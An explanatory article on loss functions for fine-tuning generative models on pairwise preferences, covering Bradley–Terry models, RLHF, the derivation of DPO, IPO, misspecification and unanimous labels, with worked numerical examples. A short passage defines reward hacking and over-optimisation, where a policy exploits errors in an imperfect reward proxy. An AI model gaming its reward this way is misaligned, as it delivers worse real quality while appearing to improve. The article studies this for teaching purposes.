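# Loss functions for fine-tuning generative models on pairwise preferences

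## From a comparison of two answers to a training loss

Fine-tuning on pairwise preferences adjusts a generative model using judgments about which of two outputs is better. A person, or another model standing in for one, reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A loss function uses the recorded picks to assign a number, the loss, to the model's current behaviour, and training then changes the model's parameters in small steps to lower the loss. Developers of language models apply the method after the initial training on large amounts of text, and the same idea applies to models that produce images or video.

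Two losses have shaped much of the discussion. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed a logistic loss (DPO) and described the resulting method as stable and simple to train. Later that year, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2023) responded with a squared-error loss, identity preference optimization (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, because they expected DPO to overfit when the recorded preferences are unanimous or nearly so. DPO still spread quickly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

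### Records and policies

The training data consists of comparison records, each with a prompt x, the preferred answer y⁺ and the rejected answer y⁻. The records do not show how much better y⁺ was, or whether another reader would have agreed.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on the method, reports that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores in its first experiments, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in tests on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are noisy too. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers on 38% of the sentiment items and 46% of the items that asked for a summary of a forum post.

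For this reason the theory treats a label as a random draw. Azar and colleagues imagine asking a randomly chosen person which answer they prefer. The label is 1 with probability p, the share of people who prefer the first answer, and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains only the draws, so p is unknown.

The policy, written π, is the generative model in training, seen as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. A language model builds its answer one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and has a probability for each next token in view of everything before it. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum over the tokens t₁ to tₙ:

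log π(y | x) = log π(t₁ | x) + log π(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log π(tₙ | x, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A three-token answer with token probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5 has probability 0.1 and log-probability −2.30. (All logarithms are natural.) The sum of the tokens' log-probabilities is much easier to handle than the product of their probabilities. For a hundred tokens at 0.5 each, the product is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ and the sum is −69.3.

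Training also needs a reference policy, π_ref, to measure how much the policy changes. The reference policy is a frozen model, usually identical to the policy at the start of training. By then, the model has normally gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers.

### Scores, and the route through a reward model

To get from picks to numbers, most methods assume that each answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one answer to the other. The Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, makes this exact:

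P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.39 gives 0.8. Equivalently, the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), equal the difference between the two scores. Because the formula depends only on this difference, adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt changes no prediction. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula with a different scale. The model is an assumption about how people choose, and real choices may violate it.

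With that assumption one can fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a score. The reward-model loss for one record is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

which is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the choice on record. Minimising its average over the dataset is ordinary maximum-likelihood estimation. If the network scores both answers equally, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 the loss drops to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13. Ziegler and colleagues used a version of this for a choice among four answers, which reduces to the formula above when there are only two.

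*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that the reward model overfit in a single pass when the researchers shuffled all the comparison pairs into one dataset. Labellers had seen K answers to each prompt together, which yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs. Because these pairs overlap, a thousand of them can provide much less evidence than a thousand independent comparisons.

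The second stage trains the policy to produce answers that score well. Maximising the score alone is risky, because the reward model is only an estimate, fitted on a limited range of answers, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, points out that the policy may exploit its errors. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

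The expected reward is the average score of answers drawn from the policy. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over those same answers, of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ). It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. β controls how strongly this divergence is penalized, so a large β keeps the policy near the reference policy and a small β lets it move further away to increase the expected reward.

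Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid and to preserve some randomness in the answers. In their style tasks, it was also part of the task definition, because labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic. They found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference policy, and in some experiments they adjusted β during training to reach a chosen distance.

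This two-stage pipeline is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The first stage looks like any other classification problem. The second is harder because an answer is a string of discrete tokens, so its score can't be differentiated with respect to the parameters that produced it. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trial: the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

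### Why one would want a single loss

The trials take a lot of computation. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons for their style tasks, but they then trained the policy on two million sampled texts. Training also requires keeping several models in memory and generating text from one of them throughout.

Raw scores also make training noisy, because a score is hard to interpret without a baseline, meaning the score a typical answer to the same prompt would earn. Rafailov and colleagues trace the instability of PPO to this problem. They note that the baseline does not affect the optimum, but that without one the estimated direction of improvement can vary so much from sample to sample that learning becomes unstable. Another network can be trained to predict the baseline, but it can be difficult to train as well.

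A single loss avoids the second stage. It is computed from the recorded comparisons and the policy's own probabilities for the recorded answers. Gradient descent minimises it with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. This is possible because the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss. According to Lambert, the greatest effect of such methods was to make experiments with this stage of training accessible to many more people.

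A policy trained on a fixed set of records gets no feedback on the new answers it would write. Ziegler and colleagues had already found a related difficulty in summarising forum posts. Labellers there preferred, 71% of the time, a policy whose reward model kept receiving new comparisons to one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's outputs. In the style tasks, the two policies did about equally well. The experiment compares two ways of collecting data for a reward model, so it is only indirect evidence about single-loss training, but it gives a reason to care where the recorded answers came from. The distribution that produced them is called the sampling distribution, and it may differ from both the policy and the reference policy.

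Much of the argument over single losses concerns two terms, "stable" and "reward hacking". A loss is stable if minimising it leads to a policy at a finite distance from the reference policy, where β controls the distance and a few changed labels or extra training steps do not greatly change it. Instability in this sense is different from the sampling noise that Rafailov and colleagues found in PPO, and a method can have one without the other. Reward hacking occurs when optimising an imperfect proxy for quality leads to poor quality. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formalises essentially this definition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes "poor" more precise by defining it as a lower true reward than that of a base policy.

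### The margin, and an example with five labels

Single losses of the DPO and IPO kind see the policy through one quantity. For any answer, the log-ratio is the logarithm of the policy's probability for it divided by the reference policy's probability for it. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if less. The margin h is the log-ratio of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one:

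h = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x) ) − log( π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

Computing h takes four log-probabilities per record, two from each model, and Lambert shows that the code amounts to three subtractions. The reference policy never changes, so one can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset in advance and free the memory it occupies. When training starts from the reference policy, h is initially zero for every record.

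The margin measures how far training has shifted the policy toward the preferred answer, but it is easy to misread as showing which answer the policy ranks higher. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, and training shifts these to 0.3 and 0.7. The margin is now 1.35, although the policy still produces the rejected answer more than twice as often. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds this distinction into its measure of accuracy, which counts how often the policy has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy.

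A very small example, close to one that Azar and colleagues use, is enough to show the arithmetic of the different losses. One prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Five people compare the answers, and they either split 4 to 1 in favour of A or all choose A.

A policy that gives A probability 0.8 and B probability 0.2 has a log-ratio of log(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47, for A and log(0.2 / 0.5), or −0.92, for B. For a record in which A won, h is log(0.8 / 0.2) = log 4, about 1.39, because the reference policy is uniform and the two 0.5s cancel. For the one record in the 4–1 split in which B won, h is −1.39. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.8 × 0.47 − 0.2 × 0.92, about 0.19.

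The five labels also show the difference between an expected loss and a sampled loss. The expected loss is the average over the true distribution of prompts, answers and labels. Nobody can compute it outside a toy problem, because the true preference rates are unknown. The sampled loss estimates it from the recorded comparisons. Suppose the true rate for A over B is 0.8 and a reward model scores A 1.39 higher than B, which is the right gap under Bradley–Terry. Its expected loss is then 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, or 0.50. The 4–1 split matches the true rate, so it gives a sampled loss of 0.50 too. On the 5–0 split, the same reward model has a sampled loss of 0.22, and increasing A's lead would lower that figure further but raise the expected loss.

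More comparisons close this gap, so Wills and colleagues distinguish error caused by finite data from errors that would remain with unlimited data. In practice, though, each pair has few labels. Azar and colleagues observe that a true rate of 0.8 can easily look like 1 in a small sample. With five independent labels, this happens about a third of the time (0.8⁵ is 0.33), while the 4–1 split that matches the true rate occurs 41% of the time. Even five labels is a high number for one pair. Ziegler and colleagues sent only 5% of their queries to five labellers, and a pair with a single label always has an observed rate of 0 or 1, whatever the true rate is.

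## The log-ratio against a reference policy and the logistic loss

For one comparison record, the logistic loss (DPO) is

−log σ(βh)

which is the reward-model loss with β times the margin in place of the difference between two scores. The substitution may look arbitrary, but Rafailov and colleagues obtained it by working back from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective to the reward, up to a constant for each prompt.

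### Deriving the loss

Fix a prompt x and a reward r. The objective to maximise is the average, over answers drawn from the policy π, of

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

Dividing by −β turns this into something to minimise, the average of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y) / β

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

log( π(y | x) / [ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) ] )

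The average of this would be a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets, except that the bracket does not sum to 1 over all answers. Call its sum Z(x):

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β )

Dividing the bracket by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π\*, and the quantity to minimise becomes KL(π, π\*) − log Z(x). The policy has no influence on Z(x), so only the KL term matters. It is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π\*. The optimal policy is therefore

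π\*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The optimum is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the results rescaled to sum to 1. Rafailov and colleagues took this formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning, some of it from 2007.

In the two-answer example, let A have a score of 1.39 and B a score of 0, with β = 1. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and exp(1.39) is 4, so the weights are 2 and 0.5. Their sum Z is 2.5, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. These probabilities match the shares of people who prefer each answer only because β is 1 and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 5, the same scores give A a probability of 0.57. A small β instead amplifies the majority preference. With β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper, the odds of A over B are 4¹⁰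 to 1, or about a million to one, so the policy almost never produces B even though 20% of people prefer it.

For a language model, Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of a hundred tokens, so nobody can compute the sum, and even estimating it is expensive. That makes the formula hard to use for producing answers. DPO uses it in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

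r(x, y) = β log( π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

In the example, log Z is 0.92 and the log-ratios are 0.47 and −0.92, which gives back the scores of 1.39 and 0. Now subtract the reward of one answer from that of another answer to the same prompt. The term β log Z(x) appears in both and cancels, and what remains is β times the margin of the optimal policy. The Bradley–Terry model needs only this difference, so

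P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(βh)

where h is the margin of π\*. Up to this point π\* is an unknown optimum for an unknown reward. The last step puts the trainable policy in its place and fits it to the recorded choices by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average of −log σ(βh).

The cancellation works only because both answers belong to the same prompt. Suppose a second prompt has two answers, each with a score of 5. Favouring either one gains nothing, so the optimal policy matches the reference policy there, and both log-ratios are 0. Answer A to the first prompt has a log-ratio of 0.47, so by log-ratio it looks better than either answer to the second prompt, although its score is 3.61 lower. The log-ratios leave out log Z, which is 0.92 for the first prompt and 5 for the second. A rating of a single answer, such as a thumbs-up, has the same problem, because no second term cancels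 log Z(x). The term does cancel for rankings of several answers to one prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues also give a loss for these, based on the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to full rankings.

### The implicit reward

The quantity β log(π / π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. Log-ratios cannot take arbitrary values, because the probabilities must sum to 1. For instance, they cannot all be positive. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards of this form can still represent any preferences that unrestricted rewards can.

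Two rewards are equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward. They also have the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) multiplies both each answer's weight and Z(x), and so cancels. By the theorem, if β is positive and the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains exactly one reward of the form β log(π / π_ref).

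Existence follows from subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the class. By the formula for the reward, the result equals β log(π\* / π_ref), and it is still in the class because Z(x) depends only on the prompt. For uniqueness, if the implicit rewards of two policies π and π′ differ by f(x), then π′ = π exp(f(x)/β). Summing both sides over all answers gives 1 = exp(f(x)/β), so f(x) is zero. In the example, the scores (1.39, 0) and (11.39, 10) belong to the same class, and for β = 1 the log-ratio member of that class is (0.47, −0.92).

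The theorem concerns which rewards a policy can express, not whether training produces a good policy. A lemma in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) shows that every policy is the KL-penalised optimum of its own implicit reward, provided it gives zero probability to any answer that has zero probability under the reference policy. This is true even of a badly trained policy, so optimality in this sense doesn't show that training succeeded.

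### When DPO and the two-stage route agree

In the abstract of the conference version, Rafailov and colleagues write that a single stage of training can optimise the KL-penalised objective "exactly". This requires minimising the DPO loss to produce the same policy as fitting a reward model to the same records and then optimising the objective, which it does under several assumptions.

The derivation requires that the policy can be any distribution over answers for each prompt. It finds the distribution with the smallest KL divergence from π\*, which is π\* itself. This step fails if no setting of the model's parameters produces π\*.

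The policy and the reference policy must give positive probability to the same answers. Reweighting cannot give positive probability to an answer whose reference probability is zero, and the log-ratio is undefined there. The loss also does not determine the probability of an answer that appears in no comparison. Suppose a third answer, C, has the same reference probability as A and B but is never compared with another answer. A policy with probabilities 0.76, 0.19 and 0.05 for A, B and C then has the same loss as one with 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, because A is four times as likely as B in both. A separate reward model could also give C any score without changing its loss. The two routes therefore still have the same set of optima, but actual training runs may reach different ones.

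A minimiser also has to exist. If the labels for a pair are unanimous, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimises it.

Finally, the equivalence requires both routes to optimize over the same set of rewards. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove it for the case where the reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policies can express as log-ratios, and where the policy class contains the optimal policies. The proof rests on a general property of maximum likelihood, which is that changing how a set of candidates is parameterized does not change which candidate fits best. This holds for finite data too, so DPO also inherits any errors of a reward model fitted to the same records.

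Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the two methods still give the same policy when annotators have different preferences, as long as both use the same β. They also point out that this policy does not maximize the annotators' average utility under the KL penalty. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that either one produces the policy people want.

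### Policies that cannot express the true reward

No language model is unrestricted. Even billions of parameters are few compared with the number of possible prompts and answers, so raising one probability shifts others along with it. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does in this case, assuming that the labels do follow a Bradley–Terry model with some true reward. (Preferences that no score fits are a different problem.)

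Their main result describes DPO as a projection. Among the rewards that the policy can express, DPO selects the one whose predicted preference rates are closest to the true rates. The distance is a KL divergence summed over pairs of answers, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, the weights make no difference, because the distance is zero for every pair. Otherwise, a better fit on some pairs means a worse fit on others, and the frequencies determine how DPO balances them.

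Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the answers probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At θ = 0 it equals the uniform reference policy. The best answer is y₂, so θ should be negative. But suppose nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. People prefer y₁ to y₃, and the policy can fit that preference only by raising θ, which makes y₁ more likely and y₂ less likely.

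The true reward gap between y₁ and y₃ is 1, and with β = 10 the implicit rewards match it at θ = 0.1. The probability of y₂ then falls from 0.333 to 0.301, and the expected reward falls from 2 to 1.97. If nearly all the comparisons were between y₁ and y₂ instead, DPO would arrive at θ = −0.05 and an expected reward of 2.02. Two-stage training with the correct reward ends near θ = −0.05 however often each pair is compared. It can never do worse than the reference policy, because the penalty is zero at θ = 0 and any move away from it must raise the expected reward by at least as much as the penalty.

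The example assumes unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum, so the failure does not require noisy labels, scarce data or a poor optimiser. It does require unbalanced data. If the other two kinds of comparison are equally common, θ becomes positive only when comparisons of y₁ with y₃ are more than about 3.6 times as common as either of the other kinds. The general analysis relies on a linear approximation that is accurate for large β, when the policy stays close to the reference policy. The example proves that DPO can make a policy worse under ideal conditions, but a one-parameter policy is poor evidence of how often this happens in a large network.

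Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) construct related cases in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. In one, DPO learns a constant reward and returns the reference policy unchanged at every β, while two-stage training with a more expressive reward model moves the policy toward the two better answers. Gopalan and colleagues note that this case depends on a symmetric reward, and that in their own example the policy gets worse.

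Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the implicit reward of each recorded answer. A penalty confines these numbers to directions that would not change the two-stage optimum, so they can account for the part of the true reward that the policy cannot express. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons labelled by AI, and tested it on the exam questions of MMLU-Pro. The base model answered 25.4% correctly, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. In several subjects, including biology, history and law, DPO scored below the base model. These results do not establish that misspecification caused DPO's lower score, because the true reward is unknown and two extra variables per record could change training in other ways.

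### Reading the gradient

The minimum of the loss is only part of the story, because training stops after a limited number of steps. Each step follows the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, backwards. For one record it is

∇ loss = −β · σ(−βh) · [ ∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x) ]

A step against this gradient follows the bracket, which points toward a higher probability for the preferred answer and a lower one for the rejected answer. Only the difference between the two log-probabilities enters the loss, so the preferred answer can still become less likely if the rejected one falls faster. The frozen reference policy contributes no gradient of its own. It enters only through h, in the middle factor σ(−βh), which weights the record. (An appendix to the DPO paper prints this factor with the two answers swapped, which would give the largest weight to the records that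 the policy already fits best. The main text has it right.)

| βh | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The weight is one minus the probability of the recorded choice under the implicit reward. A record at βh = −2 has about seven times the weight of one at 2, and about 130 times the weight of one at 5. Training therefore concentrates on records that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly. The implicit reward is measured relative to the reference policy, so every record has a weight of 0.5 at the start of training, whether or not the model already ranks the preferred answer higher.

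The weights also explain why training settles when labels disagree. With the 4–1 split and β = 1, once A's probability reaches 0.8, each of the four records in which A won has a weight of 0.2, and the one in which B won has a weight of 0.8. The total weight is then 0.8 in each direction, so the gradients cancel and the policy stops changing.

β appears twice in the gradient. As the outer factor it scales the step, and inside the weight it determines how far the policy moves before the push fades. At β = 0.1, the margin has to reach 20 for the weight to fall to 0.12, which means that the ratio of the two probabilities has changed by a factor of almost 500 million. As Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, observes, the dataset and the chosen β fix the distance from the reference policy at which DPO is aiming, whereas some reinforcement learning runs adjust the penalty along the way.

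Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without the weight. The gradient then raises log π(y⁺ | x) and lowers log π(y⁻ | x) with constant strength, and the reference policy has no effect. This is essentially their "unlikelihood" baseline, which has an optional coefficient on the lowering term. They left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because its answers were generally meaningless. The two sample summaries they print mostly repeat the word "when".

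They blame the unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and simple arithmetic is consistent with that explanation. A log-probability has no lower limit, and cutting the probability of a rejected answer from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻²¹ improves the unweighted loss as much as cutting it from 0.01 to 0.001, although the output would not noticeably change. Training continues to lower such probabilities, and because all answers depend on the same parameters, this can harm the rest of the model's behaviour. Disagreement among readers does not stop the process. In the 4–1 split, four equal pushes toward A outweigh one toward B at every probability, so the policy moves toward certainty on A, as it would with a 5–0 split. DPO's weight removes most of the pressure from records with a large margin, but it never reaches zero.

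### The experiments of 2023

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the results are mainly of historical interest. In their most controlled experiment, the model had to continue the openings of film reviews, each two to eight tokens long, in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier served as the true reward. The base model, GPT-2-large, generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the continuation with the higher classifier score was preferred in each of the six pairs per opening.

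The researchers then carried out 22 training runs across several methods, with four values of β from 0.05 to 5 for DPO and four KL targets for PPO. Every 100 steps they measured the policy's average reward and its KL divergence from the reference policy. Comparing both is fairer than comparing reward alone, because a method can usually gain reward by moving further from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL value, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. That version had no reward-model error to exploit, so its lower reward points to a problem in the optimisation step. The set-up favoured DPO in that the compared answers came from the reference policy. The labels were also free of noise. For an unrestricted policy, the DPO loss has no finite minimiser on such data, so how far each DPO run moved from the reference depended on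 the length of training as well as on β.

The Reddit post summaries had no true reward to measure, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO about 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable next token. At higher temperatures, which make the output more random, PPO's win rate fell as low as the base model's, while DPO's fell less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in this training, DPO won 36% of comparisons against human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

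The result of a direct comparison between the two methods depended on the judge. Human readers preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its instructions asked for a concise summary and 47% of the time when they did not. Rewording the instructions therefore changed the result by seven points, more than the four-point gap between 61% and 57%.

The dialogue experiment offers less of a comparison with PPO because the researchers could not find a prompt or temperature at which a publicly available PPO model beat Pythia-2.8B, the base model for their DPO run. They instead compared DPO with generating 128 answers to each prompt and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well with much less computation.

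The DPO paper describes the method as needing almost no tuning. According to Lambert, people outside the original team did not find the data and settings that made it work well until around autumn 2023. He thinks DPO today leads to a good model but not the best one, although the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 still used it in 2025.

On the claim that DPO is stable, Rafailov and colleagues tracked win rates during training in the dialogue experiment. The rates were fairly steady across temperatures but declined slightly toward the end. They asked whether this was reward over-optimisation, in which the trained objective keeps improving while the quality it stands for gets worse, but did not settle the question.

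## What the logistic loss assumes about preferences

DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are the policy's implicit rewards. An exact fit requires the log-odds of every preference to be finite, so no answer can beat another every time. The log-odds of preferring A to C must also equal the log-odds of preferring A to B plus those of preferring B to C, because score differences add in this way. Real preferences can violate either condition.

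### When every label agrees

In the example with two answers and five labels, let h be the margin of A over B. After a 4–1 split, the sampled loss is

−0.8 log σ(βh) − 0.2 log σ(−βh)

If four of five labels favour response A, the average loss is −0.8 log σ(βh) − 0.2 log σ(−βh), where h is the margin. Its slope is zero where σ(βh) = 0.8, which gives h = (log 4)/β, or about 1.39/β. A larger β therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, as intended. If all five labels favour A, the second term disappears and the loss is −log σ(βh). Its slope, −βσ(−βh), is always negative, so the loss keeps falling as h grows and has no minimum at any finite h.

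Azar and colleagues make the same point using the optimal policy. If everyone prefers A to B, the gap between the two scores must be infinite under the Bradley–Terry model. The optimal odds of B against A are the reference odds times exp(−gap/β), so they are zero for every β. Raising β from 0.1 to 100 to keep the policy near its starting point would therefore not change the optimal policy, which never produces B.

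The table shows the approach to this limit, for a uniform reference policy.

| Share preferring A | Log-odds | Optimal probability of A, β = 1 | Optimal probability of A, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| 1 | infinite | 1 | 1 |

With β = 5, the penalty still holds A's probability at 0.80 when 999 people in 1,000 prefer it. The penalty fails completely only when the preference is exactly unanimous, which is rare among true preference rates but very common among observed ones. A pair usually has few labels, so the observed rate can be 1 when the true rate is 0.8. Minimizing the sampled loss can therefore exclude an answer that a fifth of people prefer, or even the answer that most people prefer if the pair's only label came from the minority.

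### A general objective

To locate the source of the problem, Azar and colleagues write down a family of objectives. For each prompt, the policy should maximise

the average of Ψ( P(y preferred to y′) ) − β × KL(π, π_ref)

where y comes from the policy, y′ comes from the sampling distribution, and Ψ (psi) is any function that never decreases as the preference probability rises. The optimum has the same form as before, except that the reward is now g(y), the average of Ψ over the possible opponents y′.

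Let Ψ(q) be the log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and suppose that the Bradley–Terry model holds. If q is the probability that y is preferred to y′, then Ψ(q) = r(y) − r(y′), and g(y) is r(y) minus the average score of the opponents. That average is the same for every y, so dropping it doesn't change the optimum. The result is the KL-penalised reward objective, which has the same optimum as DPO.

Log-odds have no upper limit, and they grow faster as a preference rate approaches 1. Raising the rate from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the log-odds as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Any bounded Ψ would keep g finite, so the KL penalty would still have some effect. Azar and colleagues choose Ψ(q) = q and derive the squared-error loss (IPO) from it.

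### How much the argument proves

Azar and colleagues trained very small policies to check the prediction. The first chose among three answers and was trained on one comparison per pair: *a* beat *b*, *b* beat *c*, and *a* beat *c*. After 18,000 steps of DPO, it put essentially all its probability on *a* for every β they tried.

Unanimity on each pair is not enough to cause this. If the third record is c over a instead, the wins form a cycle, and the three margins must sum to zero. Raising one lowers another, so the loss has a finite minimum at the reference policy, where h = 0 for every pair. (Azar and colleagues mention this dataset but do not train on it.) The minimum is missing only when the answers can be split into two groups with at least one comparison between them, and one group wins every such comparison.

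A further experiment was meant to show that DPO gives zero probability to an answer that never wins. In the dataset as printed, two of the answers each beat the other once and the third is never compared, so nothing in it would move DPO away from a uniform reference policy. The reported result would make sense if the third answer had also lost once.

All these results concern where training ends up if it runs for long enough, so an obvious remedy is to stop early. Azar and colleagues accept that this limits the overfitting, and it may help more than the lack of a minimum suggests. Under plain gradient descent in the two-answer example, once βh is large, each further increase of 1 in βh takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before, so the policy drifts without limit but ever more slowly. Azar and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each step by the recent size of the gradients,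 so their policies would slow down much less. But early stopping makes the final distance from the reference policy depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as well as on β.

A toy policy has a free parameter for each answer, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Suppose 100 records pose much the same choice in different words, with one label each, and 80 of the labels favour the same kind of answer. A policy that treats the prompts alike must use one margin for all of them, so its loss is minimised at the same margin as after a 4–1 split. A policy that can tell the prompts apart can memorise the 20 exceptions and push every loss toward zero. Sharing parameters therefore helps only to the extent that the model does not memorise the labels. The InstructGPT reward model overfit in a single pass, which suggests that large networks may memorise quickly.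 Sharing also does not help when preferences really are close to unanimous, as with fluent text over garbled text, because nearly all the records then push the margin in the same direction.

The two-stage route has the same problem in theory, since a reward model fitted to unanimous labels also needs an infinite gap. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is smaller in practice because developers regularise the reward model, so that it underfits. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use one such regulariser in their theory. They add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, which guarantees a minimum at finite scores. With λ = 0.1, unanimous labels for A produce a gap of 2.1. The second stage then gives A a probability of 0.89 at β = 1 and 0.60 at β = 5, so β again affects the result.

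However, this effect comes from the limit on the scores, not from the second stage. A DPO run that stopped at βh = 2.1 would give exactly the same policy. The explanation therefore depends on developers restraining reward models more than they restrain policies. This is plausible, but the experiments of Azar and colleagues do not test it, because they compare only DPO with IPO. Developers can also restrain DPO directly, for instance by label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain.

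### Preferences that no scores fit

The other condition can fail even when no preference is close to certain. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to B, 90% prefer B to C, and 90% prefer A to C. These preferences consistently rank A first, B second and C third, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all three rates. A rate of 0.9 requires a score difference of log 9, or about 2.20. Fitting the first two pairs therefore puts A's score about 4.39 above C's, and the model then predicts that 98.8% of people prefer A to C.

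If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit puts neighbouring scores 1.63 apart. The predicted probabilities are then 0.84 for A over B and for B over C, which is too low, and 0.96 for A over C, which is too high. More labels or a larger model would not improve the fit, because the restriction comes from assigning one number to each answer.

Wills and colleagues measure this kind of failure with a quantity they call triangle-curl. Write f(y, y′) for the log-odds that people prefer y to y′. For any three answers, the curl is

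f(y₁, y₂) + f(y₂, y₃) + f(y₃, y₁)

If f is a difference of scores, each score is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero for every three answers, we can fix one answer y₀ and define the score of y as f(y, y₀), and all the log-odds are then differences of these scores. Triangle-curl is the average of the squared curl over triples of answers drawn independently from the sampling distribution. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds, apart from pairs that have no chance of being drawn.

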